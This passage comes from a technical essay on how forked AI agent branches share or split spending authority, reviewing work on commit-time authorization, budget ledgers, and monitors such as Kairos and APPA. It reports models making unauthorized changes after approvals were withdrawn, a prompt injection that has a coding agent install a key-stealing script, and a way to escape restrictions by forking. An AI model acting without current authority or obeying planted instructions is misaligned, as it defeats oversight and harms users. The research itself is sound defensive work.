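This changes the result for the party if both suppliers want the full price as a deposit on day 2. The forecast comes out on day 3, so the company must deposit $1,200 to keep both bookings before it knows whether it will rain, even if it later gets $600 back. $600 is enough only if the company can wait for the forecast before paying.

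### Stopping a branch leaves its promises in force

Stopping the desk branch on day 2 does not cancel its $600 order, just as stopping a hotel branch does not cancel the traveller's booking. If the parent returns the $600 to the budget, the monitor will let another branch spend it, and $1,200 will be due on day 5.

Zhu and Wang describe how a parent can make this mistake without noticing. A coordinator is allowed two paid calls and gives one each to workers A and B. B makes its call. A sends a payment request but gets no reply, so the coordinator declares A dead and reassigns its call to B. B makes that call too, and then A's original payment goes through. The coordinator divided the budget correctly at every step, yet three payments went through under a limit of two, because it took the missing reply as proof that A hadn't paid. Zhu and Wang propose a protocol that keeps the amount reserved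 until there is evidence of the outcome, however long that takes.

Kurz and colleagues require the same of a bank when it is unsure whether an instruction arrived. A timeout may pass the case to a person, but it must not erase the exposure. A late acknowledgement isn't necessarily evidence of a breach, because it may confirm a payment the bank committed before withdrawing the authority, so investigators need to know which happened first.

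Cancelling the desk order requires a new message to the dealer and perhaps a cancellation fee, so somebody needs authority for that too. The branch that placed the order has lost its authority, and perhaps nobody has assigned the task to another branch. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (2026) describes a case across two organisations, in which a letting agency's agent causes a failure but the token for fixing it came from the customer's own agent. The paper treats who must then act as a matter of contract and liability, which capability tokens can't currently express. Some effects can't be remedied, such as the wrong person reading an email.

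### Authority that lapses before the effect

A branch that delays may also act after its permission has ended. For example, a company may approve a purchase in the morning and change its mind at noon, but the branch still places the order in the afternoon. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this "authorization decay" and notes that expiry dates on tokens are only a partial remedy. A token may still be valid after the task is finished, or expire halfway through it.

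The remedy is to check authority when the action takes effect. In the banking tests, a version that relied on the state at an earlier assessment released 23 payments among 123 cases that it should have blocked, while the versions that checked current state released none. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, develops this into a general rule called commit-time authorization. "Commit" here has its database meaning, the moment at which a service makes a change permanent. At that moment there must be one complete justification for the exact change, which can include five kinds of evidence:

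- Nobody has withdrawn the approval.
- The facts behind the approval still hold.
- Any work that had to come first is finished.
- The approval covers this exact change.
- The run or branch that proposes the change may still act.

An approval that matches the exact change is always necessary, and the policy states which of the other items apply. A complete justification must also come from a single approval. Suppose approval 3 is still in force but was for version 7 of a support ticket. Approval 4 was for version 8, the current version, but the approver has withdrawn that approval. A system that checks each item separately finds an approval in force and a matching version, so it allows a change that nobody currently approves. Santos-Grueiro's program, CommitGate, rejects this combination but accepts another approval if it is complete and current.

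CommitGate checks the evidence before it forwards the request, but the approver could withdraw the approval a moment later. The resource service therefore repeats the check and makes the change in one indivisible step. If a different service manages the approvals, that service issues a short-lived reservation that can be used once, for one exact change. The resource service checks the reservation and uses it up as it makes the change.

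A reservation can remain valid after the approver withdraws the approval it depends on. In one test, the service issued a reservation at time 10 that was due to expire at 12. The approver withdrew the approval at 11, but the reservation still worked until 12. If the reservation is valid for a period *τ* and each service's clock is within *ε* of a common time, it stops working at most *τ* + 2*ε* after the service issues it. For withdrawal to take effect immediately, the approver must also be able to revoke reservations, or the two services must coordinate each change.

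Santos-Grueiro checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The main theorem states that if every change passes through the service's indivisible check, every change in the log had a complete justification when it was made. This holds for any sequence of events in which approvals begin and end. The proofs assume honest issuers, unique identifiers and a policy that lists all the relevant facts. They cover the model but not the Python code, the cryptography or recovery after a crash.

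An experiment with five language models shows the need for such a check. Each model worked through 18 tasks, such as updating a record, with instructions to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind that approval still held. Partway through, the researchers withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The table gives the number of runs in which the model completed the task with an unauthorized change.

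| Model | No signal | Notice of the change | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Claude Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider refused some requests. Some changes were invisible to the models, which partly explains the first column. The last column is more worrying because the models could have gotten the information by asking. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but the other models did so in at most half of theirs.

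The protected service let no unauthorized change through, but that result was guaranteed because the service and the scoring applied the same rule. In a separate comparison that was more informative about timing, the approver withdrew an approval just after the last check. A client that had rechecked immediately before writing still made the change in all 15 runs, while the reservation system refused it in all 15.

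CommitGate itself added little delay. Compared with a simpler program that made the same decisions, it increased the typical time for the first check by 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds. The whole process, including the reservation, typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Competition between workers was a bigger problem. When 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded each time, because its change created a new version and the other reservations were for the old one. A furniture budget with a version number would likewise turn away 15 of 16 competing branches, even if it had enough money for all of them. The policy should instead check whether enough money remains.

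*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that several other recent systems also check authority when an action takes effect. These checks don't replace the record of exposure. If the company has approved the desk, the chairs and the cabinet separately, all three approvals are current on day 0 and all three purchases pass, unless the policy also requires enough uncommitted money.

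The check also has to happen at acceptance. If the company withdraws its approval on day 2, a check on day 5 will block the payment, but the dealer will still be entitled to the money. Kurz and colleagues let each bank state whether a payment it has committed but not yet sent needs a fresh check. A fresh check can prevent a mistake while a payment still exists only in the bank's own books, but for the desk's payment it would only make the company pay late.

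## Splitting authority among the branches

A shared record of exposure prevents overspending, but every branch has to consult it before each purchase. The company could instead divide its $1,000 among the three furniture branches before they start. Each branch's monitor could then prevent overspending by tracking only that branch's share and commitments.

A parent splits its authority if the branches' shares add up to no more than it had left and it gives up whatever it hands over. Attenuation requires neither condition, so the family of 13 agents could spend $13,000 even though no agent had a higher limit than its parent.

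### Why the total cannot grow

Let *B* be the original limit. Let *D* be the exposure from everything that any branch has committed so far, including branches that have since stopped. Let *R* be the sum of what all running branches have left, counting the parent if it is still running. The claim is that *D* + *R* ≤ *B* after any number of steps. The proof is by induction:

- At the start, *D* = 0 and *R* = *B*.
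- When a branch with *r* left commits an amount *a* between 0 and *r*, *D* rises by *a* and *R* falls by *a*.
- When a parent with *r* left forks, it hands out shares *s₁*, …, *sₙ*, each at least zero, with *s₁* + … + *sₙ* ≤ *r*. If the parent keeps the remainder, *R* stays the same. If the parent stops, *R* stays the same or falls.
- When a branch stops with money left, *R* falls and *D* stays the same.

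No step increases *D* + *R*. Since no branch has less than zero left, *R* ≥ 0 and therefore *D* ≤ *B*. The argument doesn't depend on how many branches there are or how often they fork.

*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves a similar result for trees of agents that write code. For each of six resources, a parent's own consumption plus its children's budgets must stay within the parent's budget. Retries draw on the same budget, so repeated failures don't increase the total. Software can check the planned budgets for the whole tree before the first language model call, but it must still stop each agent from exceeding its own budget during the run.

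### How Zhu and Wang's ledger forks an agent

Zhu and Wang's ledger for keeping tokens unique is part of a complete protocol for splitting authority. They designed the protocol for agents that modify their own code. Without it, each new version of an agent could inherit the original's full limits.

The protocol treats every version as a separate "generation". The ledger computes a generation's identifier from its registered contents, its parent and earlier ancestors, the original grant and a new serial number. The contents are eight fields, including the code, the choice of model and the security configuration. Three furniture branches would share all these inputs except the serial number.

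A fork is a single transaction in which the ledger does the following:

1. It confirms that the parent is active and that nobody has revoked any of its ancestors.
2. It confirms that each child has this parent and no other, and has an approval from a certifier whom the proposer doesn't control.
3. It works out what the parent has left from its grant and its receipts, and checks that the children's budgets add up to no more.
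4. It checks that no two children hold the same effect label, which names a kind of protected action.
5. It checks the resulting set of active generations against the original grant and against a separate ceiling for the whole population.
6. It permanently stops the parent, which Zhu and Wang call fencing, and activates all the children.

The parent and its children can therefore never act at the same time. If the runtime accidentally sends the same fork command twice, the second attempt fails because the parent has already stopped. A parent that needs to keep working would have to continue as one of its own children.

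Past spending stays on the account. If *c* is everything that generations under one grant have ever spent, and *b_g* is what active generation *g* has left, the ledger maintains

*c* + Σ *b_g* ≤ *B*,

which is the invariant from the proof. If an agent spends $250 of its $1,000 and then forks, its children can share at most $750.

The rule about effect labels is rather coarse. If one label covers all payments to suppliers, only one furniture branch can pay suppliers, so the company would need separate labels for desks, chairs and cabinets. The rule also stops two branches from holding a protected right that is safe to copy, such as the right to read a particular file. Zhu and Wang's general model can count how many generations hold a permission, but their prototype does not implement this.

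Rolling an agent back follows the same procedure as replacing it with a new version. Suppose version 3 has spent 90 of its 100 tokens and the operator wants to restore version 1. The ledger creates a new generation with version 1's contents and version 3 as its parent. This generation needs new approvals and can receive at most the 10 tokens that version 3 has left. In a test of ordinary replacement with these amounts, the successor could spend only the remaining 10.

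As in AgentCap and DelegateGuard, revoking an ancestor disables all its descendants. This includes a branch that was offline at the time, because the ledger checks a generation's full ancestry before every protected action.

A generation can't have two parents, so two branches can't pool their budgets in a joint successor. The protocol also has no transfers between siblings, and the parent is no longer active, so if a branch stops with money left, nobody can spend it. Someone independent would have to issue a new grant, which the ledger accepts only when no generation in that population is active.

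### The theorem and the evidence for it

Zhu and Wang prove that when a parent forks, the children's combined allocation never exceeds what the parent had left, and that the parent's remainder can go into only one fork. By induction, the same bound applies to the combined allocation of all active generations at the leaves of a tree of forks.

The theorem rests on ten assumptions, including complete mediation, a ledger that nobody can rewind, authentic identities, complete ancestry records, indivisible transactions, and truly independent certifiers. The system must also classify actions correctly, which may be the hardest requirement for agents that can make promises by email.

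The conservation result also covers only one original grant. *FactGate* (2026), a system that limits how much data an agent can extract, charges a task and all its descendants to one ledger. If a person approves a second independent task for the same data, that task gets its own ledger, which doubles the amount available. Zhu and Wang's population ceiling limits what active generations have left at any one time, even under a new grant. But under a $1,000 ceiling, a company could still issue a second $1,000 grant once its agents had spent the first.

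To test the protocol, Zhu and Wang wrote 32 cases and decided in advance whether the ledger should allow each one. They also applied four simpler rules to the same cases.

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 |
|---|---|
| Accept an agent while its session is live | 14 |
| Refuse any agent whose contents have changed | 18 |
| Revoke along recorded delegations | 23 |
| Check each successor separately against the original limits | 29 |
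| Full protocol | 32 |

The score of 29 out of 32 overstates how well separate checks work for branching agents, because 24 of the cases concern changes to an agent's code or configuration and only a few involve several descendants sharing a limit. The failure that matters here, letting siblings copy a budget, was one of the three errors.

An independently written checker accepted all 64 records of the runs (each case ran through two interfaces). It rejected all 28 records that the researchers had falsified, even though the researchers had recomputed the checksums. The crash tests replaced one agent with one successor, so none interrupted a fork. Zhu and Wang also connected the ledger to modified agents from two public projects, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In both, the successor could act and the ledger refused the old version. These tests are evidence that the implementation works,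 but the guarantee about forks depends mainly on the proof.

### Loans that return to the parent

A parent that keeps working could lend authority to its children instead of giving it away. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime for AI agents written in Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. The runtime can fork an agent from any point in its recorded history, so two branches can try different approaches. Their work can then be compared, and the unsuccessful branch retired with its history intact.

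Each agent in L3M can have a budget of "fuel", counted in language model calls. A parent lends fuel to the children it starts, and the runtime refuses any loan larger than what the parent has left. When a child retires, its loan returns to the parent. Eisenach and colleagues prove that after one batch of loans,

Σ (child's limit) + (parent's remaining fuel) ≤ (parent's limit).

The proof does not cover a whole run, which would include later loans and returns. As with Khan's refunds, the parent should get back only what the child didn't use. If a child borrowed 40 calls, made 30 and returned all 40, the total would grow by 30.

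If the budget is money, the parent also can't take back what the child has promised but not yet paid. L3M can rewind an agent and restore the files it changed, but it can't recall a web request that has left the host machine, such as one that accepted a dealer's offer.

L3M also treats permissions differently from fuel. A child's permissions must lie within its parent's, but the parent keeps its own and siblings can hold the same ones. Two branches with access to a dealer's website could each place an order there while using very little fuel.

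### Checking the amounts

The conservation proof requires every share to be at least zero. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, reports a bug caused by failing to check this. Concordat is a Python library that limits an agent's use of tokens, tool calls and dollars. When one agent hands work to another, the library subtracts the second agent's allowance from the first agent's.

Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances. A parent with $1,000 could therefore give a child −$500 and be left with

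$1,000 − (−$500) = $1,500.

The two amounts still add up to $1,000, so a check on the total would pass. The inequality *D* + *R* ≤ *B* also still holds. But *R* can now become negative, so the inequality no longer limits *D*, and the parent can spend $1,500.

Version 0.0.4 requires amounts to be finite and non-negative. It also prevents a child from having an unlimited budget for anything that its parent has in limited supply. Requiring finite amounts excludes "not a number", a special value that programs use for some undefined results. Checking whether this value is greater than any number always gives "false", so a check that refuses an allowance only if it is greater than the parent's balance would let "not a number" through.

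Rounding can cause a smaller error of the same kind. Three shares of $333.34 add up to $1,000.02, so a program should count in whole cents and round down.

A correct split also fails to limit spending if nobody records what the branches spend. An earlier version of Concordat kept running agents after their dollar budget ran out. Even the corrected version relies on the application to report dollar costs, because the library has no price data.

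### Shares too small to spend

Suppose the company gives each furniture branch an equal share of $333.33. If the desk costs $600, no branch can buy it, although the parent could have and the branches' combined shares would still cover it.

Equal shares can also block purchases when the company can afford everything. If the budget is $1,000 and the desk costs $400, the chairs $250 in total, and the cabinet $250, the whole order comes to $900. But the desk branch is $66.67 short, while the other two branches each have $83.33 left over.

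Uneven shares help if the parent can predict the prices. The table shows which purchases each division would permit, with shares and prices listed in the order desk, chairs, cabinet.

| Shares | Only a desk, at $600 | $400, $250 and $250 | $250, $400 and $250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $333.33 each | Nothing | Chairs and cabinet | Desk and cabinet |
| $400, $300 and $300 | Nothing | Everything | Desk and cabinet |
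| $600, $200 and $200 | Desk | Desk | Desk |
| No division | Desk | Everything | Everything |

However, the parent may have started the branches because it didn't know the prices. The problem is worse when the branches are looking for alternatives. If all three are comparing desks at around $600, at most one can have a large enough share, because two such shares would exceed $1,000. The parent would have to choose which branch could buy a desk before seeing any offers.

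In their paper on delegation across machines, Zhu and Wang point out that the parent may also have to prepare for branches that never start. If the runtime might start ten branches, each equal share is only $100, even if just three run. Repeated forking also shrinks the shares. If each furniture branch divides its share equally among three more branches, each of those has about $111.

Splitting a budget among branches lets each one spend its share without contacting the parent or the other branches. Zhu and Wang argue that some advance division is unavoidable if branches must be able to spend while cut off from each other. Suppose two branches lose contact when there is enough unassigned money for one more purchase. Neither can tell whether the other has spent it, so if both may buy, they can overspend. A safe rule therefore has to assign the money before they lose contact. This matters less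 for branches on one machine, which can usually ask the parent to reserve money for each purchase as it comes up.

### Moving money between branches

Transfers can make some of the stranded money usable. If the chairs branch pays $250 and passes its remaining $83.33 to the desk branch, the desk branch has $416.66 and can buy the $400 desk. The conservation proof still holds because one share falls by as much as the other rises, so *R* doesn't change.

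A single ledger can make both changes in one step. When the branches keep their accounts on different machines, Zhu and Wang first put the money in transit, which means it has left the sender's account but neither branch can spend it. A separate record then changes from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled", and that change is final. As with an unanswered payment request, a timeout doesn't count as cancellation. If the connection stays down, the money may remain in transit indefinitely.

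This system can also merge shares, unlike the protocol for self-modifying agents. It treats a budget as a set of units, each with exactly one owner, and does not merge two shares that contain the same unit. Without this check, two branches that referred to the same $100 from an ancestor could combine their references and count it as $200.

Transfers don't settle which branch should get the money. If the desk and the chairs each cost $600, both branches need more than they have. Each may keep its share, hoping to receive the other's, and their offers could expire while they wait. The parent could compare the offers and choose, but the branches would then no longer be deciding independently.

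### Rights that come in one piece

Some rights can't be divided. For example, only one branch can hold the right to sign a single contract with a furniture supplier. The parent must either choose that branch before the offers are in or transfer the right later.

*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (Sidik, Levi and Kimhi, 2026) describes a system that replaces an overloaded agent with two specialised children and a coordinator. A language model proposes how to divide the tools, and ordinary software rejects the proposal if it gives both children the same tool or gives either child a tool the parent lacked. The system also assigns each item in the parent's memory a privacy level from 0 to 4, and gives items at level 3 or above to at most one child. In the published algorithm, if both children need such an item, neither gets it, which protects the information but could leave both unable to do their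 work.

Dividing tools can still be useful when a task has separate parts. With simulated tools, Sidik and colleagues found that splitting the agent raised the success rate on coding tasks from 3.3% to 61.7%. But separate tools may act on the same resource. If one furniture branch can pay only by card and another only by bank transfer, each may be able to spend the company's entire $1,000, so the company would have to divide the money as well as the tools.

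## Copying authority to every branch

Dividing the company's $1,000 forces the parent to decide which branch can afford a desk before any branch has found one. The parent could instead give all three branches the full $1,000. Each branch could then accept a good $600 offer as soon as it found one, and no money would be stuck in a share too small to use. But together the branches could spend up to $3,000, so something other than the size of their shares has to keep the total within $1,000.

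Some rights need no further safeguard, such as the right to read a dealer's public catalogue. The right to buy a desk does. The parent can give it to every branch and add a joint rule that only one of them may finally use it. If branch *i* wants to spend *aᵢ*, and no *aᵢ* exceeds *B*, the company then spends at most

max(*a₁*, …, *aₙ*) ≤ *B*,

however many branches there are. Without a joint rule, the limits multiply as they did in the family of 13 agents, and the three furniture branches could spend $3,000 even if each kept to its own limit.

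### What existing systems copy

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, already branches by design. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context, while a fork inherits the whole conversation and the parent's system prompt, tools and model. In experiments for *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that sub-agents in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI inherit their parent's permissions. OpenCode passes on only the parent's prohibitions, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). Chen and colleagues note that a child in OpenCode can't edit the to-do list or, by default, start further children. These settings determine what each child may do, so they can't stop two children from each ordering a desk.

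*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) copies an entire running desktop, including open windows, saved credentials and logged-in browser sessions. An agent can then try several ways of filling in an online form from the same starting point and keep the one that works. Every copy starts logged in to the same accounts. Huang and colleagues warn that each branch may send messages or submit forms, and that ordinary desktops don't distinguish a trial action from a final one. Most of the copied authority is also unnecessary. On a standard set of desktop tasks, agents used about a quarter of the available types of operating system request and only a tiny fraction of more than 100,000 files. TClone therefore lets an operator restrict each copy's outside effects separately.

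### One winner per group

Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, propose a joint rule for branches on a Linux computer. In a typical case, a coding agent tries three fixes for the same bug at once and keeps one that passes the tests. The process has five parts:

1. **Freezing the parent.** The parent's files become read-only while branches exist, so the parent can't make changes that conflict with theirs.
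2. **Copying on write.** Each branch starts with a view of the parent's files. When it first changes a file, the system copies that file into a private layer, where other branches can't see it. If the branch deletes a file, the system leaves a marker so that the parent's version doesn't reappear.
3. **Forming an exclusive group.** The branches that a parent creates in one call form a group, and only one member of the group can commit its work.
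4. **Committing.** The first branch to commit wins. The system applies its deletions and changed files to the parent and advances a counter, which makes every sibling out of date. A sibling that tries to commit afterwards gets an error.
5. **Aborting.** A branch that fails can discard its private layer without affecting the parent or its siblings.

A branch can also start branches of its own. Suppose three branches pursue different designs, and each starts two sub-branches. At most one sub-branch in each pair can commit to its parent branch, and at most one of the three parent branches can then commit to the original parent. If a sub-branch could place an order after only the first commit, three sub-branches could each buy a $600 desk. The right to buy therefore has to depend on the second commit too.

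Wang and Zheng's Python library includes a method that runs several candidates and commits the one with the highest score rather than the first to finish, which would suit a company that wants the cheapest desk. However, an exclusive group, like the choice in linear logic, works only for alternatives. If the branches are buying a desk, chairs and a cabinet, the company wants all three results, but the system can't yet combine the work of several branches.

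Wang and Zheng tested the file system on an ordinary six-core computer and reported the median of ten trials. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds in a folder of 100 files and 310 in a folder of 10,000, because the system copies nothing until a branch writes. Committing or aborting a branch took longer when more data had changed.

| Changed data | Commit | Abort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 0.32 ms | 0.32 ms |
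| 100 KB | 0.51 ms | 0.37 ms |
| 1 MB | 2.1 ms | 0.89 ms |

File reads ran at 19% of normal speed in the standard mode and 82% in a faster mode. A language model call takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds, so the delays in the table would barely slow an agent down.

The original design also includes a new operating system call that starts the branches' processes and terminates the losing ones, but Wang and Zheng had not yet built it. In a later talk, they presented a working prototype that created a branch in 61 to 70 microseconds on a virtual machine. The prototype terminates the losing branches but doesn't yet support nesting. It also lacks the planned barrier between sibling branches, without which one branch could shut down another before the other commits. The measurements concern speed, so they don't show whether a hostile branch could escape its workspace.

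### Orders that outlive the losing branch

The guarantee covers files and local processes. Wang and Zheng state that aborting a branch doesn't undo what it has done over the network or to other programs and devices.

Suppose each of the three furniture branches finds a $600 desk, writes an order in its workspace, signs it, emails it to the dealer and then tries to commit. The system accepts one branch's commit, rejects the other two and discards their files. But all three dealers have a signed order, so the company owes $1,800. Isolation also makes the mistake harder to discover, because the discarded files included the branches' copies of the other two orders, and the parent's files show only one purchase.

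The company could avoid the extra orders by having a gateway send an order only for a branch that has already won. Wang and Zheng's design applies the same rule to a branch's changes, which reach the parent only after the branch wins its group. But the winner's dealer may have sold the desk in the meantime, and by then the system has stopped the other two branches, so the company has to start again. The gateway could instead send one branch's order and hold the others until the dealer answers. That keeps the alternatives available, provided their offers don't expire first.

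Wang and Zheng plan to hold network messages until a branch commits, but a branch may need a reply to a message before it can do anything else.

### Holding outward messages until someone has checked them

The monitor in *Kairos* already holds effects back, although it supervises only one agent. The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and everything it does outside that machine passes through the monitor as a file operation or network request. This includes the actions of any script the agent writes.

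A policy lists the trusted sources, the sensitive data and the recipients who may have it. The monitor refuses an effect if a rule forbids it. Otherwise, it releases the effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient's address, come from a trusted source and the recipient may have the data. It defers everything else to a decision-maker, which can be a person but was a language model in the tests. How the monitor defers an effect depends on what the agent needs:

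- If the agent changes a file, the monitor puts the change in a copy that only the agent can see.
- If the agent sends a request but doesn't need the actual reply, the monitor holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply.
- If the agent needs the actual reply, the decision-maker has to rule before the request leaves.

In one example, an online guide tells a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent records a new version of its code. The policy can't establish that the script is safe, so the monitor holds it in the private copy and lets the agent continue. When the agent records its work, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an attacker, but the monitor blocks the request. The attempt is good evidence against the script, so the decision-maker discards it.

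The decision-maker has to rule before any held effect, or anything based on a stand-in reply, leaves the machine. The prototype also stops for a decision when the task ends, or when another effect needs holding, because it can hold only one set of dependent effects at a time. If the decision-maker refuses, the monitor discards the held changes. It also has to tell the agent, because it can't remove the stand-in reply from the agent's conversation.

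The table compares agents with and without the monitor on three collections of simulated tasks. For AgentDyn and AutoDojo, the figures for agents without a defence come from the collections' publishers.

| Collection | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | Attacks that succeeded, Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
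| AgentDyn, open-ended tasks | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, attacker adapts | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

A stricter version, which refused everything the policy couldn't approve, stopped about as many AgentDojo attacks but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Deferring decisions doubled the number of tasks completed without measurably reducing security, but it used 17.7% more language model tokens in ordinary runs and 33.6% more under attack.

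Holding effects did more harm in open-ended tasks, where later steps often depend on earlier ones. Under attack, the completion rate on AgentDyn fell from 55.5% to 37.1%. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62%. A branch that exchanges several messages with a dealer could have the same problem. The evidence is limited because each configuration ran only once and the attack tests used simulated tools instead of the virtual machine.

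Suppose a separate copy of this monitor supervises each furniture branch and holds a $600 order. Each decision-maker compares one order with the company's request for a desk, finds that they match, and releases the order, so the company again buys three desks. Holding the orders gives the company time to choose, but one decision-maker has to consider them together and release at most one.

### Checking early work before anyone relies on it

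By the time a branch wins, the information it used may be out of date. Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TomasuLLM*, address this problem for coding agents, which spend a lot of time waiting for tests and other slow tools. While the main agent waits, a smaller model guesses its next tool calls and the system runs them in private copies of the workspace. If the main agent later requests the same call, it can have the result immediately. The system keeps each result hidden until then, and releases it only if four conditions hold:

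- The call is exactly the one that the main agent now wants.
- The files that the call read haven't changed, and any files it failed to find are still missing.
- The recorded output is intact and in the tool's standard form.
- The system can still apply the changes that the call made in its private copy.

Results also become visible only in the order the main agent requests them. In one case, the system checked a file's syntax early, but the main agent then edited the file. The recorded version no longer matched, so the system discarded the result and ran the check again.

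In effect, the system copies the work but leaves the right to act with the main agent. It doesn't let calls run early if they send network messages or have other effects that it can't postpone, so an order to a dealer would have to wait until the main agent decided to send it. Calls that the system can't trace reliably also have to wait.

Yu and colleagues audited 4,010 decisions about whether to use an early result and found no wrongly accepted results. They put the error rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence, although the decisions were not fully independent because they came from only 18 long tasks. They also planted 20 hidden dependencies, such as a file that changed after a call had read it, and the system handled all 20 correctly. The average speedup on three benchmarks was between 1.27 and 1.35 times.

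Wang and Zheng's system freezes the parent's files while branches are working, but it can't freeze a dealer's price or the company's bank balance. A furniture branch would therefore have to record the facts it relied on, such as a price of $600 and an uncommitted budget of $1,000. A gateway could then recheck these facts before sending the order, as the services in Santos-Grueiro's design do for approvals.

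### Approvals that stop at the fork

A branch also inherits its parent's record of past approvals. Suppose a manager approves one $600 order, and the parent forks into three branches before placing it. The approval now appears in each branch's conversation, and each branch could reasonably conclude that it is allowed to place the order.

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by not letting approvals cross a fork. A parent and child can't use approvals given to each other. Each approval covers one exact tool call, so every branch has to request its own. The manager would then receive three requests and might notice that the company needs only one desk. An automatic rule that approves any order under $1,000 would still approve all three, so whoever grants approvals has to take the other branches into account.

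Restrictions do pass to the child. APPA gives each agent a label (*R*, *t*), where *R* is the set of people who may receive its information and *t* is a level of trust. When an agent reads something with the label (*R′*, *t′*), its own label becomes

(*R* ∩ *R′*, min(*t*, *t′*)).

Reading can therefore only make the label more restrictive. If a child started with an unrestricted label, an agent could escape its restrictions by forking.

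In APPA, an agent forks to read untrusted material without restricting the parent. When a child reads a suspicious web page, only the child's label changes. The parent's label stays the same if it discards the child, but if the child returns an answer, the parent normally takes on the answer's restrictions. The parent can require the answer to have a fixed form, such as a dealer number and a price. This keeps planted instructions out of the parent's conversation, but a compromised child could still report a false price.

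Discarding a child doesn't erase its actions from the log that all branches share. The company can therefore apply a joint rule to actions outside the computer, such as allowing an order only if the log doesn't already contain one. However, an order enters the log only after a tool reports success, so two branches could both send orders before either report arrives. If the confirmation is lost, the order never enters the log. Kravchenko and colleagues suggest checking uncertain outcomes or attaching an identifier that lets the recipient recognise a repeat. Identifiers wouldn't help if the branches ordered from different dealers, because each dealer would see only one order.

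No attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs with APPA. When Kravchenko and colleagues disabled branching for one model, the share of long office tasks completed fell from 88% to 56.5%. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about approvals. The main support for that rule is a proof based on how the system limits each approval.

### When the copy is itself a party

In the furniture example, the company owes whatever its branches promise. An agent could also have its own account and make contracts in its own name. Copying such an agent raises the questions of whether the copy is a new party and whether it owes anything under the original's contracts.

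Gurney and Morstatter (2026) simulate three possible answers in *Beyond Named Mechanisms*. Sixteen providers plan routes for eight customers, and the simulation copies each provider's planning skill exactly. The customers post 64 prepaid tasks, which compete for four computing slots. The three answers involve the same technical work but set different rules for the copies.

| Status of the copy | Who owns the copied skill | Who owes the work | Who gets paid | Participants at the end |
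|---|---|---|---|---|
| New independent supplier | The copy | The supplier that takes the task | That supplier | 40 |
| Licensed capacity | The original provider | A temporary executor | The original provider | 24, plus 64 executors without accounts |
| Successor | The copy | The whole lineage, jointly | The member that does the work | 40 |

Under the first and third rules, the 16 providers, 16 copies and 8 customers make 40 participants. Under the second rule, copying adds no participants. Each task has a temporary executor that exists only until the task is finished.

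The third rule is the closest to intentional branching. A successor takes over its source's standing commitment but not its balance or later history. When a customer assigns a task to the lineage, the original and its successor share a single duty. Either can do the work, only the one that does it gets paid, and the other then owes nothing. If an agent promises a buyer one desk and then splits in two under this rule, the pair owes the buyer one desk. The pair needs a shared record of the delivery, since otherwise both might deliver.

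All three versions completed all 64 tasks, with identical routes and completion times. The simulation illustrates that the rules are consistent enough to run, but it doesn't test security. Gurney and Morstatter note that it also provides no evidence about efficiency, incentives or realism.

No task failed in the simulation, so it didn't test the cases in which the rules would matter most to a creditor. Under the licensing rule, the temporary executor owes the work but has no account. If it disappeared before a promise fell due, the customer might have nobody to claim against unless the rule also made the original provider liable. The successor rule has a similar weakness. An agent with $1,000 could promise to pay a dealer $600 on Friday, create a successor, spend its own money and close its account. The successor would inherit the promise without the money to keep it. This problem couldn't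 arise in the simulation because all the providers started with empty accounts.

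## Keeping authority in escrow with the parent

The successor in that example couldn't pay the dealer because no part of the original agent's $1,000 was reserved for its $600 promise. With escrow, the parent, or a ledger acting for it, keeps the whole budget and sets aside the cost of each promise before a branch makes it. A branch can look for desks and bargain over prices, but it holds no money of its own.

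### Escrow in databases

The technique comes from databases. In 1986, Patrick O'Neil described an escrow method for numbers that many transactions change at the same time, such as the stock of a popular product. With ordinary locking, the first transaction locks the number until it finishes, and the others wait. With escrow, each transaction reserves the quantity it may need and leaves the rest available to others. If a warehouse has 100 chairs and two orders reserve 30 and 50, a third order can reserve 20 immediately, but it can reserve 40 only if one of the first two is cancelled. Reserved chairs leave the stock when their order is completed and become available again if it is cancelled.

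Bounded counters adapt the idea to copies of a database that sometimes lose contact. As Zhu and Wang describe them, they divide the right to reduce a number among the copies, so that each can act alone without pushing the number below its minimum. For example, three ticket offices with 100 seats between them might hold the right to sell 40, 30 and 30. An office that runs out must get more rights from another office or stop selling. In effect, this splits authority and allows transfers. A parent can combine this approach with escrow by keeping most of the budget and giving each branch a small allowance to use when it can't reach the parent.

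### The admission rule

Let *B* be the limit, *C* the amount already settled, *r₁*, …, *rₙ* the active reservations, and *a* the most that a new commitment could cost. The ledger admits the commitment only if

*C* + *r₁* + … + *rₙ* + *a* ≤ *B*.

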